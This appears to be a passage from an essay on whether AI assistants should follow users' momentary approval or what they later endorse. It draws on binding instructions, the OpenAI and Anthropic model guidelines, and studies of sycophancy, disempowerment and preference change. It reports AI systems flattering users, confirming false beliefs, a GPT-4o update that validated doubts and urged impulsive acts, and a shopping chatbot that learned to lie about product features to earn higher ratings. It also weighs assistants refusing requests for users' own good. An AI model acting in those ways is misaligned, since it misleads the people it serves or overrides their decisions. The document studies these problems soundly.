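The strongest device is a binding instruction. In Homer's story, Ulysses had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without going to them. He told the sailors to tie him tighter if he begged for release, and he blocked their ears with wax. Jon Elster, who used the story in his work on self-control, defined binding oneself as making a decision now to make a particular later decision more likely. The economist Thomas Schelling collected modern examples, including a clinic in Denver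 where people addicted to cocaine could write a letter confessing their drug use, which the clinic would mail if a test showed that they had relapsed. A doctor might address the letter to his licensing board.

When the assistant enforces an instruction like this, it acts on Mara's authority and not on its own forecast of what she will regret. But she can't foresee everything when she gives the instruction. If snow closes the school on Wednesday evening, she no longer has to get up early, but the assistant will still refuse to play the episode.

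### Who may cancel a binding instruction

Schelling pointed out that the law does little to help people bind themselves, because someone who makes a promise to herself can also release herself from it. Mara did this on Wednesday when she canceled her morning instruction as soon as it began to annoy her. An instruction that binds her needs a rule about who may cancel it.

| Who may cancel | What happens at eleven on Wednesday | Cost |
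|---|---|---|
| Mara, at once | She cancels and watches the episode | The instruction doesn't bind her |
| Mara, from the next morning | She goes without the episode and can be free of the rule on Thursday | She loses an evening even if she has a good reason to cancel |
| A friend she has chosen | She has to call the friend and explain | Embarrassment, and a burden on the friend |
| The assistant, if it thinks circumstances have changed | It makes an exception if snow has closed the school | The assistant again judges which of her wants to follow |
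| Nobody before a fixed date | She goes without the episode | She can't correct a mistake in the rule |

For a bedtime, letting Mara cancel from the next morning seems best. She keeps the final say over how she lives, except during the hours when she expected to misuse it. She should also choose the exceptions and an end date when she gives the instruction, and the assistant should not be able to extend it. Stricter rules make sense when a single lapse can do great harm. GamStop, a British service that blocks people from gambling websites at their own request, makes them choose a period of at least six months and doesn't let them cancel early.

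This arrangement still favors what Mara wants when she gives the instruction over what she wants when she has to live with it. Schelling didn't assume that people are always wiser when they give the order. If Mara sets a strict bedtime every Sunday and is miserable every night, the rule may be the mistake, and a good assistant would mention this when she next renews it.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

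On October 29, 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values because instructions don't address every situation. Human agency is one of the new version's five underlying values. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

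Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes the passage closest to Mara's case. In it, OpenAI warns that a model that optimizes for immediate approval will fail people when they most need its abilities. It also warns that a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants undermines that person's agency. In one example, a user may come to regret sending an angry email. The model can raise the possibility and help the user reflect, but it must not treat its prediction as "a decision the user has already made."

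OpenAI thus defers to the user once the model has warned them. Under this rule, an assistant couldn't refuse Mara the episode just because it was 80% sure she would regret it. As Mowshowitz puts it, the model should warn people that they are being idiots and then let them be idiots. The user's authority has limits, since OpenAI sets boundaries and developers direct their own applications within those boundaries.

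Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. Mara's Wednesday is a difficult case. She made one decision in the morning and the opposite one at night. Both were her own decisions rather than the assistant's predictions, so a rule against acting on predictions doesn't determine which one to follow.

Anthropic's 2026 document *Claude's Constitution* leaves more room for the model to judge what is good for a user. Askell and Carlsmith ask Claude to give weight to a user's long-term flourishing as well as her immediate interests. They note that it is easy to build technology that serves people's short-term interests to their long-term detriment. They want people to return to Claude as they would to a trusted friend, because it does them good and not because they feel compelled to.

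The constitution accepts reliance on Claude if the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn to write it. That changes if she has said she wants to improve her own skills, or if Claude can reasonably infer that depending on it isn't in her interest. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can provide it while showing that it cares about her having other sources.

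By this standard, Mara can let Claude write her worksheets unless she wants to get better at writing them. Her evenings are harder to judge because she rejects her reliance on the assistant when she reflects on Wednesday morning but defends it that night. A standard based on what she wants "on reflection" therefore still has to specify when she reflects.

Anthropic wants Claude to respect a user's decisions about her own life, though Claude may voice concerns. Askell and Carlsmith count unrequested moralizing and condescension among Claude's possible faults, and they don't want it to ask more clarifying questions than a simple task needs. A model that followed these rules would probably make one remark about Monday's plan and then play the episode. Anthropic acknowledges in the document's preface that Claude may not always behave as intended.

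Claude also has to respect reasonable product decisions by operators, the businesses that build services on it. A streaming company could presumably ask it to recommend the company's own shows. But an instruction to keep tired viewers watching would conflict with the rule against fostering excessive engagement. The argument about consumer AI predicts this kind of conflict.

### Unwanted friction, hidden judgments and rival products

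An assistant that slows Mara down for her own good is paternalistic, and describing the delay as protection for her agency doesn't change that. Defenders of the view answer that every design influences people. For example, the streaming company chose autoplay, which makes it easier to stay up. That influence is a good reason to leave autoplay off until Mara turns it on, but a weaker reason to add a delay she hasn't asked for.

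Whether she can remove the delay at a calm moment, such as a Sunday afternoon, seems to matter more. If the assistant explains the delay then and she keeps it, the delay is her own choice. If she removes it and the assistant puts it back, the assistant is being paternalistic, even if she sleeps better.

People who appeal to "agency" may also be judging which wants are good without saying so. Three hours of television every night worry people more than three hours of Bach or prayer, yet a nun's vows rule out far more options than a streaming subscription does. One way to check for this bias is to change only the content. If an assistant left Mara unable to stop listening to Bach, someone who cares about her agency should object as strongly as if she were unable to stop watching television.

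One could also examine her ability to revise her wants, without ranking them, by asking whether she can name other things to do with an evening and whether she can manage a week without the assistant. The nun would probably do well on a similar test, because she can explain what she gave up and why.

This view helps somewhat with Bob and Diana, whose cases we couldn't tell apart from the scores alone. If conspiracy theories teach Bob to dismiss any evidence against them, they damage his ability to change his mind, whereas exercise doesn't damage Diana's. But once Bob believes the theories, he will say that he has finally learned to think for himself, so we can't rely on his own account to detect the damage.

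*Constructive Alignment* also accepts that an AI may need to intervene when existing preferences reflect harms such as addiction or discrimination. Somebody has to decide which preferences those are, so protecting agency still requires some judgments about what is good for people, though probably fewer than an objective list does.

Even if the judgments are sound, users may leave. If Mara's assistant makes her wait at eleven and a rival doesn't, she can switch to the rival, and then her old assistant can't remind her of anything. Every company therefore has a reason to remove friction before its competitors do.

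When she chooses an assistant could matter. By the earlier figures, on Sunday she values a late night on Tuesday at −2. If she expects to give in on Tuesday, she should be willing to sacrifice up to 2 on Sunday for an assistant that will hold her to her plan. But if she is naive in O'Donoghue and Rabin's sense, she believes she will go to bed as planned anyway and sees no reason to make that sacrifice. Some of the people who most need such an assistant will therefore not buy one.

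A binding instruction to one assistant also achieves little if Mara can open another app. GamStop avoids this problem by covering every online gambling company licensed in Great Britain, so people who have excluded themselves can't move to another licensed site. The scheme is possible because those companies need a license and have to check who their customers are. A company doesn't need a license to show someone the next episode of a series. Extending the scheme to AI assistants would also require a shared register of what people have asked them to refuse, which advertisers would pay a lot to obtain.

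## Evidence on whether people later endorse what they approve at the moment

Mara asked for a late episode on Tuesday and regretted it the next morning. If most people are like her, approval at the time of asking is a poor guide to what they will endorse later, and an AI that follows it will often do things its users later wish it hadn't. If few people are like her, then delays, binding instructions and idealized advisers address a rare problem, and the view that the AI did its job is right about nearly everyone. Which is true is an empirical question. Researchers have begun to study it, but they need to ask people at least twice to learn whether they endorse a choice later, and in most studies they have asked only once.

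### How often conversations with Claude risk harm

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analyzed 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 on Claude.ai, the consumer version of Anthropic's assistant. They asked how often a conversation "disempowers" its user, meaning that it makes her beliefs less accurate, her value judgments less her own, or her actions less consistent with her values. Transcripts seldom show what a user values, so the researchers mostly rated a conversation's potential to disempower her, on a four-level scale from none to severe. The rates in the table come from a summary by Anthropic, where Sharma and McCain worked.

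| Kind of potential | Example of a moderate case | Example of a severe case | Severe cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion: the user may come to believe something false | The AI validates a questionable belief | The AI confirms a delusion, or makes up facts | 1 in 1,300 conversations |
| Value judgment distortion: the user leaves moral judgments to the AI | She regularly asks it what is right, or whether she is a good person | She says she trusts only its ethical guidance | 1 in 2,100 |
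| Action distortion: the user leaves personal decisions or actions to the AI | She hands over some significant decisions | She hands over many, in several areas of her life | 1 in 6,000 |

Claude models did the rating so that no researcher had to read anyone's conversations. A small model first removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a larger model rated the rest. On a test set, more than 95% of the larger model's ratings fell within one level of a human's. That is a lenient standard on a four-level scale, since a model that rated every moderate case as severe could still meet it.

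The risk varied much more by topic than by kind. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with about 5% for health and for society and culture, and less than 1% for software development. Software made up about 40% of use, which partly explains the low overall rates. For someone like Mara, who consults an assistant about her evenings and her friends, the 8% rate is the relevant one.

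However, a conversation with the potential for harm doesn't always lead to harm. A person who asks Claude what to text a date and sends its exact words may have said just what she meant. Sharma and colleagues therefore also looked for signs that something had gone wrong, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, signs of distorted actions in 0.018%, and no signs of distorted value judgments. In a service with 100 million conversations a day, those rates would mean about 48,000 and 18,000 cases.

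Sharma and colleagues consider these rates a lower bound, because people who regret following a chatbot's advice often don't come back to tell it. But rating errors could make the figures too high. If the rating model wrongly flagged one conversation in 5,000, those errors would account for about two fifths of the false-belief cases.

### When users approve and when they stop

Claude.ai has thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and pressing either one sends the conversation to Anthropic. Sharma and colleagues rated more than 500,000 of these conversations, from late 2024 to late 2025, and compared the proportion of thumbs-up in each group of conversations with the proportion across all of them.

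| Type of conversation | Approval compared with the baseline |
|---|---|
| Moderate or severe potential of any of the three kinds | Higher |
| Signs that the user adopted a false belief | Higher |
| Signs that the user made a value judgment that wasn't her own | Lower |
| Signs that the user acted against her own values | Lower |

The first row suggests that users like these conversations when they have them. The group in the last two rows was more likely to include unhappy users, because the signs of a distorted action often included an expression of regret. Someone who sent Claude's message and was glad of it would not be in that group. These rows are therefore weak evidence that people withdraw their approval once harm has occurred. The results show that some people delegate a decision and later regret it, but not how many of those who approve will come to regret it.

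Most of the regretful users had sent messages that Claude wrote or coached them to write, often to romantic interests, relatives and former partners. Some got rejected or blocked. They told Claude "it wasn't me" and "you made me do stupid things", which is close to what Mara says on Wednesday morning. Their complaint is somewhat stronger than hers, because in experiments on blame, onlookers mostly hold a person responsible for what she specifically ordered, but these users asked for help and Claude chose the words.

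By contrast, most users who adopted false beliefs expressed continued belief rather than regret. Some became convinced that the police or intelligence agencies were watching them, or that a dead person was alive and stalking them, and thanked Claude for opening their eyes. Some canceled subscriptions, ended relationships or confronted the people they suspected, with consequences that included lost money, legal trouble and isolation.

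The difference is probably due to how quickly people discovered their mistakes. A rejection can arrive within minutes of a bad message, but someone who believes in a conspiracy can treat each setback as more evidence of it. So a lack of regret doesn't prove that no harm was done. A company that counted only regrets would record the fewest from the users its AI had misled most thoroughly, and might conclude that it was serving them well.

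These users resemble conspiracy-theorist Bob, but their case is easier to judge because they have made a factual mistake, whereas Bob's preferences had changed. People who wrongly believe they are under surveillance would presumably want to be told. Informed preferences therefore explain what went wrong, even though regret doesn't reveal it. They explain much less about someone who gradually adopts Claude's opinion of her husband. Sharma and colleagues compare such cases to people who lose themselves in a relationship and notice only decades later.

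All of these approval figures come from people who chose to rate their conversations. Anthropic points out that they may differ from other users, and that they probably rate unusually good or bad conversations most often. They also rated whole conversations, so we can't tell whether the same person would have preferred a more restrained reply. People in trouble may approve simply because they are grateful for the company. The topic of conversation doesn't explain the pattern in approval, which was the same within every topic.

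### How training on approval rewards flattery

Users' approval matters more when developers train on it, often through a preference model that predicts which answer people would favor. Suppose 62% of users approve of a reply that takes their side in a quarrel, and 58% approve of one that raises a doubt. Few people would notice this difference in daily use, but training keeps shifting the assistant toward the reply that scores higher, and after enough rounds it may take the user's side almost every time. Sycophancy can arise this way even though no one asked for it and users approve of candid replies almost as often.

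In April 2025, OpenAI released an update with this fault to GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes to the model's training, including an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The updated model flattered users, but it also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

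A small number of users who tried OpenAI's 2025 update to GPT-4o before its release seemed to like it, but some expert testers said its behavior felt slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, so it had to weigh the two reactions, and it went with the users. It finished the release on Friday, April 25, changed the model's system prompt on Sunday night and began to withdraw the update on Monday. It has since called the release "the wrong call". In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), it said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

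This episode shows that a company can test a model on real users, get a favorable result, and within days decide that the model is unfit to use. It doesn't quite show that users changed their minds. The people who liked the update in the trial may have kept liking it, while others complained. OpenAI also judged the model by its own published rules, which already discouraged sycophancy.

A preference model doesn't necessarily favor disempowering answers. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts likely to draw out disempowering replies, such as a user asking Claude to decide something for her, and sampled 32 answers to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5. Then they selected the answer the preference model scored highest from larger and larger batches. If the model had favored disempowering answers, they would have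 made up more of the selections as the batches grew. Their share barely rose or fell.

That is better than one would expect from the thumbs-up data, but it also means the preference model did little to discourage such answers. The prompts were artificial, and the model that graded the answers was inconsistent. It sometimes passed one answer and failed another with identical advice only because the first added a phrase like "but you know best".

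### What flattering advice does to a quarrel

Experiments on personal conflicts provide the clearest evidence that people can prefer advice that serves them badly. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how often 11 AI models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. On average, the models did so 49% more often than humans. The researchers also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. The community had judged every writer to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the writer 51% of the time.

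The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined being in one of these disputes and read a reply that either endorsed or criticized their behavior. In the third, 800 people recalled a conflict of their own and discussed it over eight rounds of live chat with a model that either endorsed or criticized what they had done. Those who talked to the endorsing model felt 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologize or make amends. The effects were larger for imagined disputes. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had received the critical reply apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received the endorsing one.

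Yet people rated the flattering replies about 9% higher in quality in the live chat, and they were 13% more likely to say they would come back. According to Fortune (2026), participants rated the two kinds of reply about equally objective, so they don't seem to have knowingly accepted worse advice in exchange for flattery. Telling people that a reply came from an AI lowered their opinion of it but did not make it less persuasive.

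It is harder to say who was harmed. The person who never got an apology may have lost more than the user did, though a user who quarrels with everyone will eventually notice the damage. In the live chats, nobody had established who was at fault, so some of the users who became more confident may have been right. The study also compared endorsement only with criticism, not with a neutral reply, because people tended to take neutral replies as endorsement. Cheng and colleagues didn't contact the participants again, so we don't know how many wished a month later that the AI had talked them into apologizing, and how many were still pleased that it hadn't.

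These experiments used models of GPT-4o's generation, which companies have since replaced. About 60% of the conversations in Sharma and colleagues' main sample were with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Anthropic has released newer models since. Anthropic reports that each generation has been less sycophantic than the last, but the share of rated conversations with disempowering potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues couldn't determine why, and could not rule out that more vulnerable people had begun to send feedback. The figures for how often a model flatters its users will go out of date with each release, but the finding that users like flattery probably won't, because it is about people.

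### Rating the advice after the outcome

One remedy is to ask for the rating later. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, point out that someone who rates advice right after receiving it is really rating her own forecast of how it will turn out, and the AI has just influenced that forecast. In simplified form, they compare two quantities:

foresight value = Σ b(s) × U(s)

hindsight value = Σ P(s) × U(s)

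Each s is a way things might turn out, and U(s) is how good that would be for the user. The number b(s) is the probability she gives to that outcome after talking to the AI, and P(s) is its probability according to a separate simulation that has no access to the conversation.

Suppose Mara wants a television with a very sharp picture. Buying one is worth +1 to her if the picture is sharp enough and −1 if it isn't, and the model on sale has only a 20% chance of being sharp enough. If a chatbot convinces her that the chance is 90%, she buys it. The purchase's foresight value, calculated from her belief, is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, but its hindsight value, calculated from the real chance, is 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6. If the chatbot tells her the truth, she buys nothing, and both values are 0. Training on foresight therefore rewards the chatbot for lying to her, whereas it would be rewarded for telling the truth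 if it were trained on hindsight.

Liang and colleagues trained small chatbots to advise on shopping, restaurants and online courses, using ratings given in hindsight. For each piece of advice, a larger model simulated what the customer would choose and what she would then find out, before rating the advice. They call this method reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. When they instead trained the shopping chatbot on immediate ratings, its ratings rose steadily while the real benefit to customers fell below zero. It had learned to claim that products had features they lacked.

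They then tested two versions of the shopping chatbot on 200 people. Each participant had a requirement to meet, such as a particular screen resolution, and could question the chatbot before deciding whether to buy. Participants rated the service immediately and again after buyers learned whether the product met the requirement. Buyers could then return the product, and the researchers counted a return as regret.

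| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating, from 1 to 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome, from 1 to 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual benefit, from −1 to 1 | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A company that compared the two chatbots by their immediate ratings would have found no real difference, and might have released the one that most buyers regretted using. Because the same people gave both the immediate ratings and the later judgments, this is the most direct evidence that people can approve of something in the moment and not endorse it later. It is also evidence that developers can make the two judgments agree.

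But it concerns a narrow kind of regret. Buyers wanted the same thing before and after the purchase, and were dissatisfied because the chatbot had misinformed them. Mara's assistant told her the truth. A simulation of Wednesday morning would accurately predict her headache, and an assistant trained on the resulting ratings might learn to refuse her on Tuesday, which she would resent at the time. Hindsight feedback gives her later judgment priority without establishing which of the two is right.

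The method also assumes that the user's preferences stay the same. If the AI can change them, training on later ratings gives it an incentive to do so. The buyers learned that the chatbot had misled them only because the researchers told them. Left to themselves, the Claude users who believed in conspiracies would have given excellent ratings in hindsight. The simulation avoids this problem only if it includes facts that the user would never have discovered. All the chatbots were versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3, small models that are now long out of date, but the problem comes from the timing of the ratings, and a more capable model could exploit it better.

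### Feeds that people keep scrolling

Recommender systems have relied on momentary approval for longer than chatbots have, usually by measuring engagement such as clicks, replies and time spent. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) gives the example of a guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. Her host may conclude that she loves chips and refill the bowl, even though she was hoping he would take it away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would have been fine. The paper shows that a platform can make the host's mistake even if it wants only to make its users happy.

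In their model, a user has an impulsive self and a considered self. After each item in a feed, the impulsive self goes straight on to the next one with probability p. Otherwise the considered self decides whether to continue. The considered self gets a value v from each item until it has had enough, and after each item it still wants more with probability q. The time each item takes would be worth W if spent away from the platform.

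On average the considered self wants 1/(1 − q) items. Once it has had enough, the impulsive self carries on for another p/(1 − p) items before it lets go. The session therefore lasts

n = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

items, and is worth v/(1 − q) − W × n to the considered self. The table uses invented values, with v = 2 and W = 1.

| Feed | p | q | Items viewed | Value to the considered self |
|---|---|---|---|---|
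| Original | 0.5 | 0.8 | 6 | +4 |
| More gripping | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | +1 |
| More gripping still | 0.9 | 0.8 | 14 | −4 |
| More rewarding | 0.5 | 0.9 | 11 | +9 |

The user is worse off when she goes from 6 items to 9 and better off when she goes from 6 to 11, but a platform that measures only session length would count both changes as improvements. In the third row, a visit is worse for her than no visit, so a user with enough foresight stops visiting, and her measured engagement rises until she does. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that this is why people who quit a platform "cold turkey" are often among its heaviest users.

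The model assumes that the considered self's preferences are the real ones, much as economists do when they remove present bias by setting β to 1. But a person who loves gossip and disapproves of herself for it might reasonably regard the impulsive self's preferences as her real ones.

Data from Twitter suggest that what people engage with differs from what they say they want, but not uniformly. In February 2023, Milli, Carroll and colleagues collected two sets of tweets for each of 806 users (*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, 2023). One set was the ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown first, and the other was the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. They asked users whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

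Overall, people slightly preferred the tweets that Twitter's ranking chose to recent ones from accounts they followed, by 0.06 standard deviations. But the political tweets it chose were angrier, and people wanted them less than the recent political ones, by 0.18 standard deviations. So the complaint that feeds ignore what people want holds mainly for political content. Both differences are small, and they come from a single two-week period before Twitter became X.

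Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed that ranked tweets by what people said they wanted. It contained less anger and less hostility between parties, mostly because it removed tweets from the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common. Asking people what they want instead of watching what they click may therefore just satisfy a different weakness. People answered as they looked at each tweet, so the study compares two kinds of approval in the moment and doesn't test what people endorse later.

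### Phones, limits and what people say they would choose

Mara's attempt to bind herself resembles what real people did in a 2020 experiment with about 2,000 American adults, described in *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026). Participants installed an app that tracked their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. One group could also use it to set daily time limits, which took effect the next day and which people usually couldn't override on the spot. Setting limits was optional and unpaid, yet 89% of the group used the feature. Over 12 weeks, their use was 22 minutes a day (16%) lower than that of people without it. They were also willing to pay an average of $4.20 to keep the feature for another three weeks.

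This is good evidence that many people don't fully endorse their own scrolling, because they paid to restrict it and kept to the restriction. It also suggests that Mara's fury at being refused is less typical than her wish for a limit. However, the researchers guided participants through setting limits that matched the use they called ideal, and Allcott and colleagues expect the feature alone would have had a smaller effect.

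Another group received $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks, and they cut it by 56 minutes a day. Six weeks after the payments ended, they still used the apps 12 minutes a day less than others, which indicates that part of the use was habit. From both results, Allcott and colleagues estimate that without self-control problems, people would use these apps 31% less, or 48 minutes less a day. They would still choose to spend the remaining 107 minutes or so.

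The average hides large differences between people:

- For 22% of participants, problems of self-control added less than 10 minutes a day.
- For 13%, they added more than 100 minutes.
- About 42% didn't want to change how much they used their phones, while about 40% wanted to cut their use by more than a fifth.

An assistant that protected everyone from scrolling would therefore annoy many people who had no problem with it, but a smaller group would be badly served without that protection and may not know they need it. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022) found in *Digital Addiction*, the original paper on the experiment, that people were partly unaware of their self-control problems, much as O'Donoghue and Rabin had suspected.

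People who overuse the apps may also still be better off with them. Allcott and colleagues put the cost of overuse at about $20 billion a year for American users. By the estimates they cite, a single platform gives Americans benefits worth between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year. When people cut back in the experiment, their well-being improved only slightly, mainly because they could concentrate better. Happiness, anxiety and depression did not measurably change. If television is similar, Mara's crime series does her some harm without making her life worse overall.

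The experiment recruited people through Facebook advertisements and took place early in the pandemic, before feeds of short videos became common. When the researchers adjusted their sample to resemble the national population, the estimated effect of self-control problems grew. Newer feeds may have increased the effect further.

### People who may want to defer

Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that users may instead approve of disempowering conversations because people have "a robust human desire to defer". The transcripts offer some support for this, since users seldom seemed pressured. They asked Claude what to say and whether they had been wrong, usually accepted the answer, and came back for more. Sharma and colleagues don't consider deference bad in itself, since children defer to parents and some adults choose relationships in which another person decides.

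Someone who hates making decisions might let an AI make them, like the results, learn everything relevant about how it chose, and do the same again. Her approval in the moment would then match her later judgment, so by the standard of endorsement nothing would have gone wrong. It would be odd to call her disempowered only because other people value making up their own minds. But a steady wish to defer can look just like an unnoticed harm, because neither produces regret.

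The phone experiment suggests a partial test. At a calm moment, an assistant could offer its users a limit on how many personal decisions it would make for them over the coming week, starting the next day. If most people declined the limit, and declined it again after seeing a record of the decisions they had handed over, their desire to defer would look genuine. If most accepted it, as they accepted limits on their phones, their thumbs-up ratings would have been misleading. The test would not work for users who believe that only the AI understands a plot against them, because they would see the limit as part of the plot.

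## Evidence on whether wants settle or keep changing

People could regret many choices and still do well in the long run if they learned from those regrets what they like. Mara might have a bad month of late nights, find a bedtime that works for her and then stop changing her instructions. The thought experiment assumes that she never stops changing them. That assumption is much older than AI, and researchers have tested parts of it.

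### Leaky jars and restless kings

In Plato's *Gorgias*, an ambitious politician named Callicles says that people should let their desires grow as large as possible and satisfy them all. Socrates answers with a story about two men who work hard to get wine, honey and milk, which they store in casks. One man's casks are sound, so once he has filled them he has no more trouble. The other man's casks leak, and he has to refill them day and night or suffer agony. Callicles isn't persuaded, because he thinks pleasure comes from filling the casks, and that a man whose casks are already full lives like a stone.

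A perfect assistant would weaken Socrates' argument, because it could keep refilling the leaky casks so that their owner never felt the agony. Socrates could still use his next example, a man who spends his whole life scratching an itch. Callicles concedes that even this man lives pleasantly. Anyone who pities him needs a reason other than pain, and the same is true of Parfit's addict, who never runs out of the drug.

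Thomas Hobbes's view was closer to that of Callicles. In *Of the Difference of Manners*, a chapter of *Leviathan* (1651), he describes happiness as "a continual progress of the desire, from one object to another." He attributes this partly to insecurity, because people want to enjoy things in the future as well as now and can't be sure of keeping what they have unless they acquire more. An assistant that reliably granted every wish would remove that reason for wanting more. But Hobbes also says that kings who have secured their power go on to want fame, ease or flattery, so he doesn't expect security to end desire. He doesn't regard endless desire as a misfortune either, because he thinks a person with no desires left could no more live than one without senses.

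Epicurus held that what nature requires is limited and easy to get, while the wealth that idle fancies demand has no limit. Once someone has eaten enough, more food can vary the pleasure but not increase it. On this view, Mara's want for sleep can settle because eight or nine hours will satisfy it, but her want for the next episode may not, because each episode ends in a way that makes her want another.

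Most of this evidence concerns new or recurring wants, not revised ones. Someone who wants dinner every evening hasn't changed her mind about dinner, and a king who wants fame after conquest may still be glad of the conquest. Mara revises her wants in a stricter sense, because she returns to the same options, such as a bedtime rule, and ranks them differently. Even if Hobbes is right about desire, people could still settle most of the questions they put to an assistant.

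### Three reasons to change one's mind

Mara may revise a request because she has learned something, because her tastes have changed, or because of noise, meaning that her answers vary for no lasting reason. An assistant should respond differently to each of these, but it can't tell them apart by looking only at her requests.

| Cause | Example | What the assistant should do | What happens if it takes the change for something else |
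|---|---|---|---|
| New information | She hears that snow has closed the school | Act on it at once, and tell her such facts before she asks | If it treats the change as noise, it holds her to a plan that no longer makes sense |
| Changed taste | After a year of lessons she prefers the guitar to television | Follow the new taste, without treating the old one as a mistake | If it treats the change as noise, it keeps serving someone she used to be |
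| Noise | She gives different answers on two similar evenings | Rely on many answers, and avoid irreversible steps based on one | If it treats the change as a new taste, it rearranges her life for nothing |

Following a new taste is safe only if the assistant didn't create that taste for its own benefit. The formal models of preference change address this problem. The boundary between a change of taste and noise is also unclear. Hobbes observed in an earlier chapter of *Leviathan* that the body changes constantly, so the same things can't always produce the same appetites in a person. When Mara goes off crime drama for an evening because she has a cold, that could count as a brief change of taste or as noise. For the assistant, it matters mostly whether the change will last.

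Noise alone can make a person's answers keep changing even when their preference doesn't. Suppose Mara always prefers early nights, but on any given day has a 20% chance of saying the opposite. The probability that two of her answers disagree is then 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32%. If the assistant asks her every day for a year, she will reverse her previous answer about 116 times.

The assistant can reduce this problem by following the majority of her last five answers. It would then be wrong about 6% of the time instead of 20%. But if her taste changed for good, the assistant would usually overrule her for two days before it followed her new taste. The rule also fails if her errors have a common cause. For example, if she is tired every night at eleven, five answers given then are little better than one.

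Mara's reversal between Monday and Tuesday doesn't fit any of the three categories well, because present bias alone can produce it. For reversals like this, the claim that revision never ends is plausible, at least while she can cancel her plans at night.

### Asking the same people the same questions

*Moral Change or Noise?* measured how often people contradict themselves. Participants imagined two patients who both needed a kidney when only one was available, and chose who should get it. Each patient had eight features, such as their number of dependent children, their years on the waiting list and how much they drank before the diagnosis. Participants judged 60 pairs per session, in up to five sessions over about two weeks. Six of the pairs appeared twice in every session, with the order of the patients and features shuffled so that people would be less likely to remember them.

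Among the 404 people who gave valid answers in at least three sessions, on average between 6% and 20% of answers to a repeated pair differed from the person's usual answer. The rate was lowest when seven of the eight features favored the same patient and higher when the advantages were more evenly divided. So people mostly repeated their answers, even though the patients were hypothetical.

People were also slightly less consistent when they took longer to answer, perhaps because they hesitated over close calls. This complicates the suggestion by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues that an AI should treat a choice made after long thought as better evidence, since a slow answer may reflect either careful thought or the lack of a clear preference.

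The researchers also fitted a simple model to each person's decisions in each session, to see whether the person's way of deciding had changed. The models agreed slightly less as the time between sessions grew (a correlation of −0.12). Pure noise would make answers from consecutive days differ as much as answers from a week apart, so some people's judgments seem to have shifted, though not by much in two weeks.

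Dividing participants at the median on both measures produced four groups:

| Answers to repeated pairs | Fitted model of decisions | People | What changed over the sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steadier | Steadier | 147 | They relied more on the features they considered most important |
| Steadier | Less steady | 49 | Much the same, but from a more complicated starting point |
| Less steady | Steadier | 55 | Little, and they kept weighing many features |
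| Less steady | Less steady | 153 | The importance they gave to different features changed substantially |

Nearly half the participants, those in the first two rows, moved toward simpler ways of deciding. Their wants may have been settling as they worked out what mattered to them by making choices. Or they may have grown tired of judging 60 pairs of patients and ignored most of the features to save effort. The choices alone can't show which happened, so the researchers recommend also asking people for their reasons.

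To see how this affects AI, the researchers trained models to predict each person's choices. When they trained a separate network on each person's answers, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the least steady group than for the steadiest. When they trained a version of GPT-2, an old language model, on everyone's answers together, the gap was only 5 points, but that model was less accurate than the separate networks for all four groups. Some of the gap was inevitable, because nobody can predict random answers. More telling evidence comes from models trained on one session from the least steady people, which usually became less accurate as more questions passed, as one would expect if those people were still changing.

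Existing training methods can give recent answers more weight if people's views have changed, or allow for mistaken answers if people are inconsistent, but developers need to know which problem they have. Giving more weight to recent answers that are merely inconsistent would make a model fit its user's most recent mistakes. The study lasted only two weeks, and most of the 1,410 people who started it didn't complete enough valid sessions to be included. Those who dropped out may have been less consistent than those who stayed.

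### Preferences that people form when asked

The psychologist Paul Slovic argued that people often construct a ranking of their options only when someone asks for one, and that the question influences the result. He and Sarah Lichtenstein demonstrated this in 1971 with pairs of bets, in which one bet offered a good chance of a small prize and the other a small chance of a large prize. Many people chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one. Of 173 students, 127 priced the riskier bet higher in every pair where they had chosen the safer one. A likely explanation is that naming a price draws attention to the size of the prize, while choosing draws attention to the chance of winning.

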